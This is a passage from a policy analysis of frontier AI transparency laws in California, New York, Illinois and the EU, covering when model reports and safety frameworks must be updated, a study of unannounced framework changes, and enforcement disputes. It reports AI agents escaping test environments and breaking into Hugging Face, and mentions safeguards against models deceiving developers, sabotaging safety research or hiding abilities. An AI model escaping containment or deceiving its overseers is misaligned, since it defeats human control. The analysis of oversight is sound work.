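The Code also requires a new version of the report at least every six months for a signatory's most capable models. OpenAI's framework puts this as a promise to "determine whether to update" at that interval, and lists three cases in which it won't consider an update necessary:

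- the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update;
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month;
- the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the Code, which involves comparing it with a model that has already been through the full process.

The exception for planned releases could leave a long gap between updates. For example, a developer that last updated its report on January 1 might decide on July 1 to skip an update because it plans to launch a better model on July 20. If the launch then slips to October and the developer doesn't reconsider, the old report will be nine months old by then. A sensible regulator would treat the exception as expiring when the developer misses the launch date.

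Restricting the six-month rule to the most capable models also leaves out older ones. A company that releases a stronger model every ten weeks will have replaced its best model twice before six months pass. Many customers may still be using the older model, but the rule no longer covers it, so they depend on the developer noticing that the model's risks have changed.

Public summaries of training data follow a separate schedule. Under the European Commission's notice on its template, a developer that trains a model on additional data after release must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data require a materially significant change. A developer that adds news articles every week can therefore publish just two updates a year. If it added millions of private medical records, it would have to update the summary before the six months were up. A new tool or system prompt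 doesn't affect the summary, because it involves no new training data.

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's model generally takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original model. A company that added 3 × 10^25 operations to a model that took 8 × 10^25 would exceed that threshold, because it added 37.5%. In California, the same company would probably have no duties under SB 53, like the startup described earlier. The European test is easy to apply for someone who knows both figures, but it would exempt a company that removed a model's safety training with a few hours of cheap fine-tuning.

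### Computing, capability, risk or the calendar

Each kind of trigger fails in a different way.

| Trigger | Example | What it misses | What it over-reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 10^26 operations in California | Efficient models; changes to tools, prompts and safeguards | Large training runs that add little danger |
| Capability | Anthropic's 2025 proposal | Loosened safeguards; changed behavior, such as flattery; abilities nobody tested | Harmless improvements, such as fluent Welsh |
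| Risk | The EU's rule for updating model reports | Dangers the developer hasn't recognized or would rather not find | Scares that turn out to be unfounded |
| Calendar | The EU's six-month rule | Anything between two dates, such as the GPT-4o update | Models that haven't changed |

Computing is the best of these for an auditor, who can check it against a company's records without judging how dangerous anything is. That makes it useful for deciding which companies the law should cover, especially if the threshold falls to 10^25 operations. But it is a poor guide to which changes matter. Removing a filter can matter even though it takes no training, while a developer might use 10^25 operations to make a model better at writing advertisements. According to IT之家, McCandlish similarly wants regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research, not only the size of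 a single training run.

A capability trigger comes closer to what people want to know, and a developer can make it fairly objective by naming a test and a score. But unless a word like "dangerous" limits the trigger, it covers many harmless improvements. It also depends on the developer testing for the right thing. For example, OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o gave good results because none of them measured flattery.

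The risk trigger best fits the purpose of these laws because it covers the virology filter change but not the Welsh-language change. However, the developer applies it, and admitting that its reasons for accepting a risk no longer hold could be embarrassing and expensive. An outside evaluator could apply the test more impartially, but would need to know about changes that companies often don't announce.

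Fixed deadlines require no judgment, and outsiders can see immediately when a company misses one. Requiring a full report at every deadline would be wasteful, but a developer could instead confirm that its old report is still accurate. A company with ten models on sale would publish 20 short statements a year if it did this twice a year for each model.

The best rule would therefore use risk to decide when a full report is necessary, and set a maximum time between reports for every frontier model still on sale, including old ones. Developers should also publish a few lines with each update, stating what changed, which tests they repeated and whether they consider the change substantial. These notes would have alerted people to the GPT-4o update and would take almost no work for a routine patch.

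Regular confirmations would also help with dangers that a developer discovers after release. In the earlier nerve-agent example, a company that had to confirm its March report in September would make a new statement knowing about the problem, so the ban on misleading statements would apply.

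## When safety protocols must be revised, and how changes must be explained

A company can change the rules for all its models at once by revising its safety framework, even if the models themselves stay the same. State and European rules both require a yearly review of the framework, but they differ in what the developer must explain, how quickly and to whom.

### Reviews and deadlines

California requires a large frontier developer to review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If the developer makes a "material modification", it must publish the new framework and its justification for the change within 30 days. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which contains the text of the amended RAISE Act, repeats both duties almost word for word.

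The Illinois General Assembly also copied the two duties. They will have no practical effect there until 2028, when the framework duty begins, and the yearly audits will cover them.

| | California, New York and Illinois | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Regular review | At least once a year | At least every 12 months after the developer puts a model on the market |
| Earlier review | Whenever the developer's own criteria call for one | When the developer has reason to believe that events have materially undermined its framework or its compliance with it |
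| Explanation | A justification, for material modifications only | A changelog of "how and why", with a version number and date, for every update |
| Deadline | 30 days | Five business days after the company approves the update |
| Recipient | The public | The AI Office; the public gets a summary only where necessary |

The state laws don't require a company to announce that it has done its yearly review of its framework. If a framework dated January 2026 is still online unchanged in January 2028, readers can't tell whether the company reviewed it each year.

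The European review is more demanding. Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a signatory must consider whether its procedures suit the models it expects to have over the next 12 months. It must also identify any times it broke its own framework and explain why. A serious incident or near miss can bring the review forward if it suggests that one of the signatory's models poses an unacceptable risk. The incident can involve a similar model from another company, so OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face may have obliged some of its competitors to reassess their frameworks.

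The AI Office can also learn of a change weeks before the public does. If a company approves a major change on Monday, March 1, 2027, the AI Office must have the new text by March 8, but Californians may have to wait until March 31. If the change removes a test for biological weapons risks, the company might release a model on March 10 without running that test, three weeks before it tells the public about the change.

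A prosecutor could object that the company must comply with its published framework, which on March 10 was still the old one. The company could reply that the 30 days would serve little purpose if a change took effect only on publication. The statute doesn't settle the point, so a cautious company would publish a change before acting on it.

### What counts as a material modification

None of the three states defines a material modification of a framework. SB 53 uses "material modifications" in its definition of a frontier model, but there the phrase refers to further training. A court might borrow from US securities law, under which a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The investor's equivalent here would be a reader who wants to know how the company manages catastrophic risk.

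Meta's 2026 revision would easily meet that test, because the old framework ruled out releasing a model that reached the "high" risk threshold, while the new one allows release if safeguards reduce the risk to a moderate level. Google DeepMind once corrected the spelling of a contributor's name, and a change like that would not meet the test.

A change Microsoft made in February 2026 is harder to classify. The company used to promise to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, and now promises to do so at least every twelve months. Microsoft could argue that this is a minor administrative change because the law requires only a yearly review, but anyone who relied on the old promise is now guaranteed only half as many discussions.

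Small changes to a framework can add up, just as updates to a model can. In both cases, it makes sense to compare the new version with the last one the company explained to the public.

### Justification, changelog and redline

A justification explains why a company changed its framework. A changelog lists the changes in the company's own words, and a redline marks every edit in the text itself. Here is how each might present Microsoft's change, using invented wording:

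| Form | Entry |
|---|---|
| Justification | "We changed our review schedule to match our legal obligations." |
| Changelog | "We now discuss improvements at least every twelve months, instead of every six." |
| Redline | A line through "Every six months", followed by "At least every twelve months" in another color |

Microsoft's changelog entry was "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". Readers learn that the schedule changed and why, but not that reviews became less frequent. The entry also suggests that the law had an unwelcome side effect, in that its minimum gave Microsoft a reason to abandon a stricter voluntary schedule.

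A redline shows every change to a safety protocol, but it informs only the people who read it. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time it had a model that needed the third, but it later dropped that promise. In May 2025 Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company's version history did not explicitly mention the removal. Although the journalist was looking for broken promises, the article did not at first tell readers that a redline linked from the same page covered the change, and the publication had to clarify it.

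A justification can be thorough and still leave changes out. When Anthropic replaced its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it argued that pausing alone would let less careful companies take the lead. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, largely accept this argument and think it better for a company to be honest about its limits than to keep promises it won't follow. But they also note that Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks from the policy without explaining why. (The company's separate legal framework still covers those risks.)

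### How much companies leave out

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measures how often companies' explanations fail to identify changes to their commitments. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the safety frameworks of the 12 companies that published one after the Seoul summit, and what each had published about its revisions. Seven of them had issued at least two numbered or dated versions. Zhu compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments through them.

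A commitment is any statement in which a company binds itself to a practice, however weakly. A change to one is material if it alters at least one of six things:

- the scope of the commitment;
- the threshold or event that triggers it;
- who must act;
- how strongly the company binds itself, such as "may" in place of "will";
- what the company will disclose;
- what happens after a particular result.

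Rewording a commitment without changing its force isn't a material change under Zhu's definition. That definition applies to single commitments, whereas the legal duty under the state laws depends on whether a company has materially modified its framework as a whole. A change can therefore meet Zhu's definition without triggering the legal duty.

Zhu then asked what a reader would learn from the company's explanation alone. A change is "announced" if the reader would know that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It is "partly announced" if the company names the commitment, or the group it belongs to, without giving the direction or substance of the change. Otherwise it is "silent". Zhu calculates two rates from these categories:

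strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Anthropic made 86 material changes to its voluntary policy between version 2.2 and version 3.0. Zhu classed 28 as announced, 31 as partly announced and 27 as silent. The strict rate, which counts both partly announced and silent changes, is therefore 58/86, or 67%. The lenient rate, which counts only silent changes, is 27/86, or 31%. The table gives examples.

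| Change | What Anthropic told readers | Category |
|---|---|---|
| It dropped a promise to pause training if its security was inadequate | It was replacing unilateral commitments with ones it considered more realistic | Announced |
| It dropped the rule requiring a full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute | It would publish Risk Reports on a new schedule | Partly announced |
| It dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards | Nothing | Silent |
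| It moved security-audit commitments to its legal framework, in less detailed wording | Nothing about the move | Silent |

In the eight revisions that companies explained, 252 of 392 material changes (64%) were unannounced on the strict measure, and 118 (30%) on the lenient one. About a third were partly announced, so a reader would know roughly where to look but would have to compare the two texts to find out what had changed.

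These rates depend on how finely Zhu divides a document. If a company weakens three related promises and mentions one of them, Zhu counts two omissions. When Zhu instead counted whole sections, treating a section as announced if the company had announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

Longer explanations did not reliably identify a larger share of the changes. Anthropic used more than 14,000 words to explain version 3.0 and identified a third of the changes. Google DeepMind used 358 words to explain version 3.1 of its framework and identified 14 of 27 changes, the best result of the eight.

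Zhu suggests that the number of separate items in a changelog matters more than its length. Zhu compares Microsoft's changelog, which had six items and a strict rate of 86%, with OpenAI's, which had twelve items and a strict rate of 57%. But OpenAI also had twice as many changes to report, so both companies published one item for every three and a half changes. The number of items per change was almost unrelated to the strict rate. How specific the items are probably matters more than how many there are.

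### Weaker commitments

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. That figure leaves out 173 new commitments, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision. Counting the new commitments as improvements lowers the share of changes for the worse to just under half.

Zhu also classed a commitment as weakened if it became stricter in one respect and looser in another. The share is 70% without those mixed cases. Relocation is also a debatable category, because a promise that moves from a voluntary policy to a legal framework may become easier to enforce. But there were only eight relocations, and leaving them out doesn't change the 75%.

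Companies were less open about changes that weakened their commitments. On the strict measure, they did not announce 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of changes that strengthened commitments. For example, when Google DeepMind dropped the doubling from its AI research threshold in version 3.0, it announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

This difference disappears on the lenient measure, where the figures are 33% and 30%. When companies weakened a commitment, they mentioned its general subject about as often as when they strengthened one, but they were less likely to make the direction of the change clear. A reader who assumes that an "updated" safeguard is a better one could therefore be misled, though the finding does not show that companies concealed the weakenings.

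The evidence for the difference is suggestive but not firm. Zhu reports a p-value of 0.022, but the calculation treats 241 changes as independent even though they come from only eight revisions. The pattern appeared in seven of the eight, but some of those contained just two or four strengthenings. If direction made no difference, a split of seven to one or more uneven would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

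Changelog writers may describe what they set out to do and overlook its side effects. Zhu points out that this would explain why many changes go unmentioned, but not why changes that weaken the protocol go unmentioned more often. Organizations that want to look responsible have a reason to publicize the safeguards they add and say less about the ones they loosen. Staff may also be prouder of new safeguards, without meaning to hide anything. Zhu draws no conclusion about intent.

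### How reliable the figures are

Claude models helped with the first classification and ran the later reliability checks. Zhu reviewed the disputed cases, and no other person classified the changes independently. Repeated runs agreed closely on which changes were material, but it was harder to decide whether a company had announced a change. On that question, two other Claude models scored 0.59 and 0.60 for agreement with Zhu on a sample of 50 commitments, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Both scores are below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

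Despite this, the strict rate was fairly stable. On the same sample, the two models' classifications gave strict rates of 52% and 55%, compared with 58% for Zhu's. The lenient rate was much less stable, falling from 53% to 30% when Zhu rechecked the disputed cases. Companies therefore probably fail to announce around half to two thirds of material changes, but the share they don't mention at all is much less certain.

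The study has no comparison group either. Banks and drug companies also revise long documents, but nobody has measured their silent revisions in the same way, so 64% could be unusually bad or ordinary.

The study also can't show whether SB 53 has helped. The strict rate was 60% for the three explained revisions before the law took effect and 67% for the five after it. But one of those five was a revision to Anthropic's voluntary policy, which the law's justification duty doesn't cover, and the mix of companies differs between the two periods.

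xAI raises the clearest legal question because Zhu could find no published explanation for any of its four revisions. The latest is dated June 30, 2026, six months after SB 53 took effect. It contains 44 material changes, 24 of which weaken, remove or relocate a commitment. The old version required a system to have a dishonesty rate below 50% on a test called MASK before deployment. The new version has only a general promise to apply risk criteria with a margin of security.

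If this document is xAI's legal framework and xAI is a large frontier developer, California seems to have required it to publish a justification by July 30. xAI may have published one that Zhu missed. If it did not, it would have to argue that the 44 changes, including the removal of its numerical limit, were not a material modification.

### Replaced files and missing versions

Readers can check a company's explanation of a change only if they have both the old and new versions. Zhu found nine cases in which a company had replaced a file without giving it a new version number. Most of the edits were harmless, such as repairs to broken text.

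Meta's replacement was more serious. In March 2025 it replaced the file for version 1.1 without changing the version number, and the new file made two material changes. The framework no longer covered models that only matched the most advanced existing ones, only those that exceeded them. Meta also changed the condition for withholding a model, from a contribution to "a catastrophic outcome" to a contribution to "a threat scenario". Because both files were labelled version 1.1, two people could have read that version and correctly described different commitments.

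SB 53 would probably now require Meta to publish a justification for such a change, but it doesn't require version numbers or dates. The EU's Code requires both. A company could also publish each file with a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if anyone edits the file. Zhu did this for the whole collection.

Old versions can also disappear. Anthropic's legal framework has a changelog covering four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but when Zhu looked, only the latest was still on its host website. According to the entry for March 2, 2026, Anthropic revised its risk tiers in all four categories to reflect its "evolving threat models and capability assessments". That may be a good reason, but without the December version, nobody outside the company can tell whether the tiers became stricter or looser. Anthropic keeps old versions of its voluntary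 policy online, so the public can check that policy's history more easily than the history of the framework that binds the company in California.

State law doesn't require companies to keep superseded frameworks online. The original RAISE bill, the New York State Legislature's *A. 6453*, would have made developers keep an unredacted copy of their safety protocol, with records and dates of any revisions, for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. The amended act has no such clause. A prosecutor in 2028 could therefore have trouble proving that a company broke its 2026 framework, because the prosecutor must first establish what that framework contained.

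The Internet Archive, a nonprofit that saves copies of web pages, supplied 14 of the documents in Zhu's collection, but it doesn't capture every page. The EU's AI Office receives each update, so it should end up with a complete series for every signatory, though it doesn't have to share what it receives. New York's AI office could build a similar archive if it required developers to send in their frameworks.

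### A duty to list every change

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change to a commitment and whether the change strengthens or weakens it, in a form that readers can check against the text. Existing duties fall short of this because a company can justify a revision without identifying everything it revised. Zhu thinks a general statement would also satisfy the EU's requirement for a changelog. However, the changelog must describe "how" the framework changed, which the AI Office could reasonably interpret more strictly, and the office can compare the old and new versions itself.

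Writing and checking the entries would take little time. At 15 minutes per entry, Anthropic's 86 changes would have taken about 22 hours. Most revisions are much smaller. When Anthropic moved from version 3.0 of its voluntary policy to version 3.1, only five of its commitments changed materially.

Disagreements about whether a change strengthens or weakens a protocol would be a larger burden. Anthropic's old policy had one threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and a higher one for dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Version 3.0 has a single threshold, for a model that could compress two years of progress into one. Dropping the lower threshold seems to weaken the policy, but Williams and Freund note that the new Risk Reports may supply some of the analysis that threshold required. A company forced to choose "stronger" or "weaker" might be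 accused of misleading the public whichever it chose. It would be better to let companies answer "mixed" or "unclear", provided they print the old and new wording side by side.

A company can also comply with the rule by publishing a list in which the important changes are hard to find. If the removal of the pause commitment were item 47 of 86, between two changes of job title, few people would notice it. Requiring companies to list removed and weakened commitments first would help, though companies would still decide which changes belonged in that group.

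A redline alone does not seem enough to satisfy the duty, though Zhu says it would do so automatically. In the revision to version 3.1, the redline marked all five material changes, while Anthropic's changelog and version history left two of them wholly or partly unannounced. But neither the redline nor the other accounts stated whether those two changes strengthened or weakened the commitments, which Zhu wants companies to disclose. A redline is also much less useful after a complete rewrite, when nearly every line is marked. Companies should therefore publish a redline alongside the list, so that readers can look for anything the list omits.

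The duty might also encourage vaguer frameworks, because a company that makes fewer commitments has less to explain when it changes them. Zhu counted 69 commitments in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and 17 in the 2024 framework of the Korean company Naver. Only an English summary of Naver's framework is public. A duty added to SB 53 would also apply only to the frameworks the law requires, so it would not have covered Anthropic's 86 changes.

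Requiring companies to keep every dated version online would burden them even less and provide much of the benefit. Anyone could then compare two versions, and Zhu's study shows that AI models can do most of the comparison. The models agreed well on which commitments had changed materially, which is what matters here. Outsiders could also use the old versions to check a company's own list of changes, which they would otherwise have to take on trust.

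Under all of these measures, a company could still weaken its framework as long as it did so openly. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 10456* (2026), introduced in May, would address this by requiring the state's AI office to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028, to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The office would then have to decide what level is unreasonable, which none of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed had managed to state as a probability.

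## Whether publication changes what developers do

Frontier AI laws set few safety rules, so their supporters rely mainly on publication to make companies safer. For that to work, five things usually have to happen in order:

1. The developer publishes accurate information.
2. Someone able to judge the information reads it.
3. That reader notices a failing.
4. Someone with power over the developer acts.
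5. The developer changes course.

If each of the five steps had an 80% chance of following the one before it, all five would happen only about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). But a company that expects critical readers may fix a weakness before publishing, so no reader has to catch it. This effect is hard to measure because outsiders never see the problem the company fixed.

### False statements and penalties

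Under California's SB 53, frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they are following their own safety frameworks.

A developer can mislead readers with a true statement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that an older model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, refused to answer or gave only a safe answer 30% of the time on one biology test. This made the model look less knowledgeable than it was. OpenAI disclosed the refusals, but a company that published only the low score, as proof that its model knew little about biological weapons, would mislead its readers.

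The ban exempts a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. Legislators added this exemption late, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. A statement has to pass both tests, so a company that sincerely believes a careless claim can still break the law. Suppose a developer announces that it monitors all internal use of its models, when in fact a fault has left some of that use unmonitored:

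| What the developer knew | Good faith? | Reasonable? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its regular checks could not have found the fault | Yes | Yes | Exempt |
| Nobody had checked the system for a year | Yes | Probably not | Violation |
| Engineers had told the chief executive about the fault | No | No | Violation |
| Engineers knew, but the staff who wrote the announcement did not | Unclear | Unclear | Depends on whose knowledge counts, which SB 53 does not specify |

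Under SB 53, a large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for a prohibited statement, a missing document, an unreported incident or a failure to follow its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. For the smallest companies that count as large, with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum per violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue. SB 53 doesn't explain how to count violations. If a company publishes a required report 100 days late, the attorney general might be able to seek up to $1 million if the delay is one violation, or up to $100 million if each day is a separate violation.

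Companies may face larger penalties under an older law than under SB 53. SB 53 does not limit remedies under existing law, and California's Unfair Competition Law lets the attorney general seek court orders and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Courts can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a state appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, after the trial judge had counted hundreds of thousands of violations. A false safety claim in an advertisement could therefore lead to much larger penalties than the same claim deep in a long system card.

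Employees can often tell when their company's description of its own safeguards is false, though outsiders rarely can. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, give the employee who made a report monthly updates, and share the reports with directors every quarter. If a punished employee shows that a protected report contributed to the decision, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same without the report. An engineer who notices a false statement but works outside the teams responsible for these risks must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

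Penalties for false statements might also lead companies to say less. Readers debated this under *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post's author replied that the penalty does more good than harm if developers have to say something sufficiently detailed about catastrophic risk, which SB 53 "probably" makes them do. It is doubtful that SB 53 requires such detail in transparency reports, where a company worried about liability can choose a short summary.

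### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public test of whether a company must keep its published promises came five weeks after SB 53 took effect. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability, meaning it might remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking.

OpenAI based this on three tests. The model had to solve professional hacking puzzles, exploit known flaws in web applications and carry out a complete attack on a simulated network. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three. OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model met the definition of High, but treated it as High as a precaution because it couldn't rule this out.

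Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a High rating brings extra safeguards. Some protect against people misusing the model, and others against the model itself deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, complained that OpenAI had apparently deployed the model without the second group of safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI had not yet published its separate legal framework, and the Midas Project treated the Preparedness Framework as binding under SB 53.

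OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It had tried to clarify the rule in the model's system card, where it wrote that the safeguards are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. According to OpenAI's tests and its internal Safety Advisory Group, the model lacked this ability. But the company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

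The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an older and weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks alone. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

An earlier reading gives some support to both sides. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a LessWrong post from April 2025, summarized the rule ten months before anyone had a stake in this dispute. It said that high cyber capability triggers safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment, "probably". That word suggests that a careful reader found the text unclear. But the summary mentions no condition about autonomy, and it ties the safeguards to heavy use by OpenAI's own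 staff, which neither side emphasized in February.

OpenAI also handled uncertainty about the two capabilities in opposite ways. It assumed that the model had high cyber capability because it couldn't rule that out, but assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy even though it couldn't measure that definitively either. OpenAI could reply that the evidence differed, because the model had passed every cyber threshold but had not shown autonomy in the substitute tests. Still, on OpenAI's own reading, assuming that the model had long-range autonomy would have required the safeguards.

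SB 53's good-faith exemption would not necessarily protect OpenAI here, because it covers statements but not the duty to comply with a framework. A company that honestly misreads its own framework can therefore violate the law, although a court could set a low penalty. Clarifying a framework in a system card is also risky, because a clarification that changes what the framework requires is arguably a material modification, which the company must justify publicly.

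The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. It has announced no penalty or lawsuit over GPT-5.3-Codex. The case shows that a small nonprofit can read a system card, compare it with a framework and get a public answer from the company within days. But nobody with authority has publicly decided what the framework meant, so the next company whose framework contains an unclear rule has no precedent to follow.

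### Risk tiers missing from later reports

A second complaint by the Midas Project depends less on interpretation. In its legal framework of May 2026, OpenAI promised to give each new model a risk tier in four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that by mid-September OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, and that the system cards gave no tiers for any of them.

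OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53. It had assessed the models under its voluntary Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It described its legal framework as explaining how those practices fit particular regulations. This account is hard to reconcile with the legal framework, which OpenAI designated as the document that California requires it to follow.

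If OpenAI assigned the tiers but kept them private, its transparency reports may have left out results that the law required it to summarize. If it never assigned them, it didn't follow its framework. Its best defense is that the Preparedness assessments cover the same risks under other names. That defense is fairly strong for cyberattacks, where OpenAI gave Astra its highest rating, but weaker for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess as a separate category. Astra's card does contain relevant evidence, such as the test with hidden answers, but readers have to work out which tier it would imply.

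Both complaints came from comparing two documents that OpenAI had published. A reader could not have found either problem from a system card alone, which is a good argument for requiring developers to publish frameworks as well as reports on individual models. But comparing documents reveals only inconsistencies between them. It would not have revealed the signs, weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, that OpenAI's agents were escaping from their test environments.

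### From disclosure to a lawsuit

State officials responded much more forcefully to the Hugging Face break-in than to either complaint about OpenAI's framework. On August 4, two weeks after OpenAI announced the break-in, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) sent the company a multistate letter criticizing it for not confirming that its supposedly isolated test environment was isolated. Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, later served a subpoena. Bonta sued the company on November 16.

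In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta uses OpenAI's own publications against it. He alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. No court has ruled on these claims. If they succeed, they will show that safety statements can have legal consequences, although the complaint's title page cites older laws, not SB 53.

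Bonta's experience also shows how little an outsider can learn without a company's cooperation. He complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. If an attorney general with subpoena powers can't get a full account, a journalist with a redacted framework is unlikely to get one.

The lawsuit may make other companies less willing to disclose incidents voluntarily. OpenAI had chosen to reveal the break-in, and a spokesperson objected that Bonta's suit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). A competitor's lawyers could conclude that staying silent is safer. A legal duty to disclose would reduce this problem because every company would have to make the same admissions and would face a penalty for staying silent.

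### Audits in Illinois

An audit can check a company's documents against what happened inside it. Starting in 2028, yearly audits in Illinois will check whether each large developer followed its own framework. The public will see a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

In a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor could examine which safeguards the company had used and its evidence about autonomy. The auditor would still have to decide what an ambiguous rule meant, but the public would get an answer from someone other than the company or its critics. That answer might come late, since the yearly report could appear many months after a problem in February. And if a company promises very little in its framework, the auditor can only confirm that it kept those few promises.

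California's abandoned audit requirement would have started in 2030, to give auditors time to develop what an analysis for the California State Assembly called a "nascent industry of AI auditors." Illinois will start in 2028. If few firms have the necessary skills by then, developers may have auditors who can check whether a document exists but can't judge the test it describes.

Auditors also need a reason to report bad news about the company that pays them. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in a two-year experiment, published in 2013, with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and the auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit even when it was well above. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat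 some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

This is some of the best evidence that accurate information can change what companies do. But the factories had a regulator that could punish them and a numerical limit that someone else had set. Illinois's auditors will mostly check whether a developer has kept its own promises, and the state will have difficulty repeating their work if officials routinely see only redacted reports.

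### Evidence that companies change course

Studies of other industries find that publication sometimes changes behavior, even when the information is already public. Since 2010, mining companies listed on US stock markets have had to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports, although the government already published those records. Hans Christensen and colleagues (2017) compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners did not have to file such reports, and found that safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13%. Productivity also fell, by about 0.9%, which suggests that the companies made real changes.

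Similarly, large American water suppliers had to start mailing customers a yearly report on water quality in the late 1990s. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead (2008) studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts and estimated that this requirement reduced total violations at the larger ones by 30% to 44%.

The most famous result suggesting that mandatory disclosure improves safety has not held up. In 2003 Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20% after Los Angeles made restaurants display hygiene grades. Daniel Ho and colleagues (2019) used better data and found the same apparent effect in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. A large salmonella outbreak before the grades began had probably made the later figures look like an improvement.

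The mining and water studies support publication in general, but frontier AI companies mostly publish their own results against their own thresholds. In contrast, government inspectors issue mine safety citations, and a water violation means that the supplier broke a standard it did not write. AI companies can improve their apparent record by changing a threshold, and Zhu's study of revised frameworks found that most changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them.

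There is one encouraging case from frontier AI. *Path to Astra* reports that OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened protections against misuse and unauthorized actions by the model. By then, the company believed that Astra met the Critical threshold in its published Preparedness Framework, which required stronger safeguards. Because the threshold was public, critics would probably have noticed if OpenAI had ignored it.

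But the delay doesn't prove that publication caused the caution. OpenAI might have waited even if the threshold had been private, particularly so soon after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It also set the threshold voluntarily, years before California required anything. Brookings observes that much of SB 53 codifies practices that major companies already claimed to follow. The law may therefore mainly stop those companies from abandoning publishing, an effect that is harder to observe than a new safeguard.

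### Whether transparency is enough

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, considers SB 53 a good first step but thinks it would be "woefully inadequate" as a national law. It objects that a company could publish a framework saying, in effect, that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it doesn't consider them important. A company could also drop a promise by publishing a new version of its framework, and SB 53 would not require it to reduce a serious danger it discovered in a model already on sale. The group wants outside verification, minimum standards, an agency that can update the rules, and emergency powers for the federal government.

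John Bailey is more favorable in *Regulating the Frontier*, an October 2026 report for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally supports free markets. He considers transparency the right starting point for regulation. That view is compatible with calling transparency a good first step, so the two positions differ more on how far publication can be relied on than on whether to require it.

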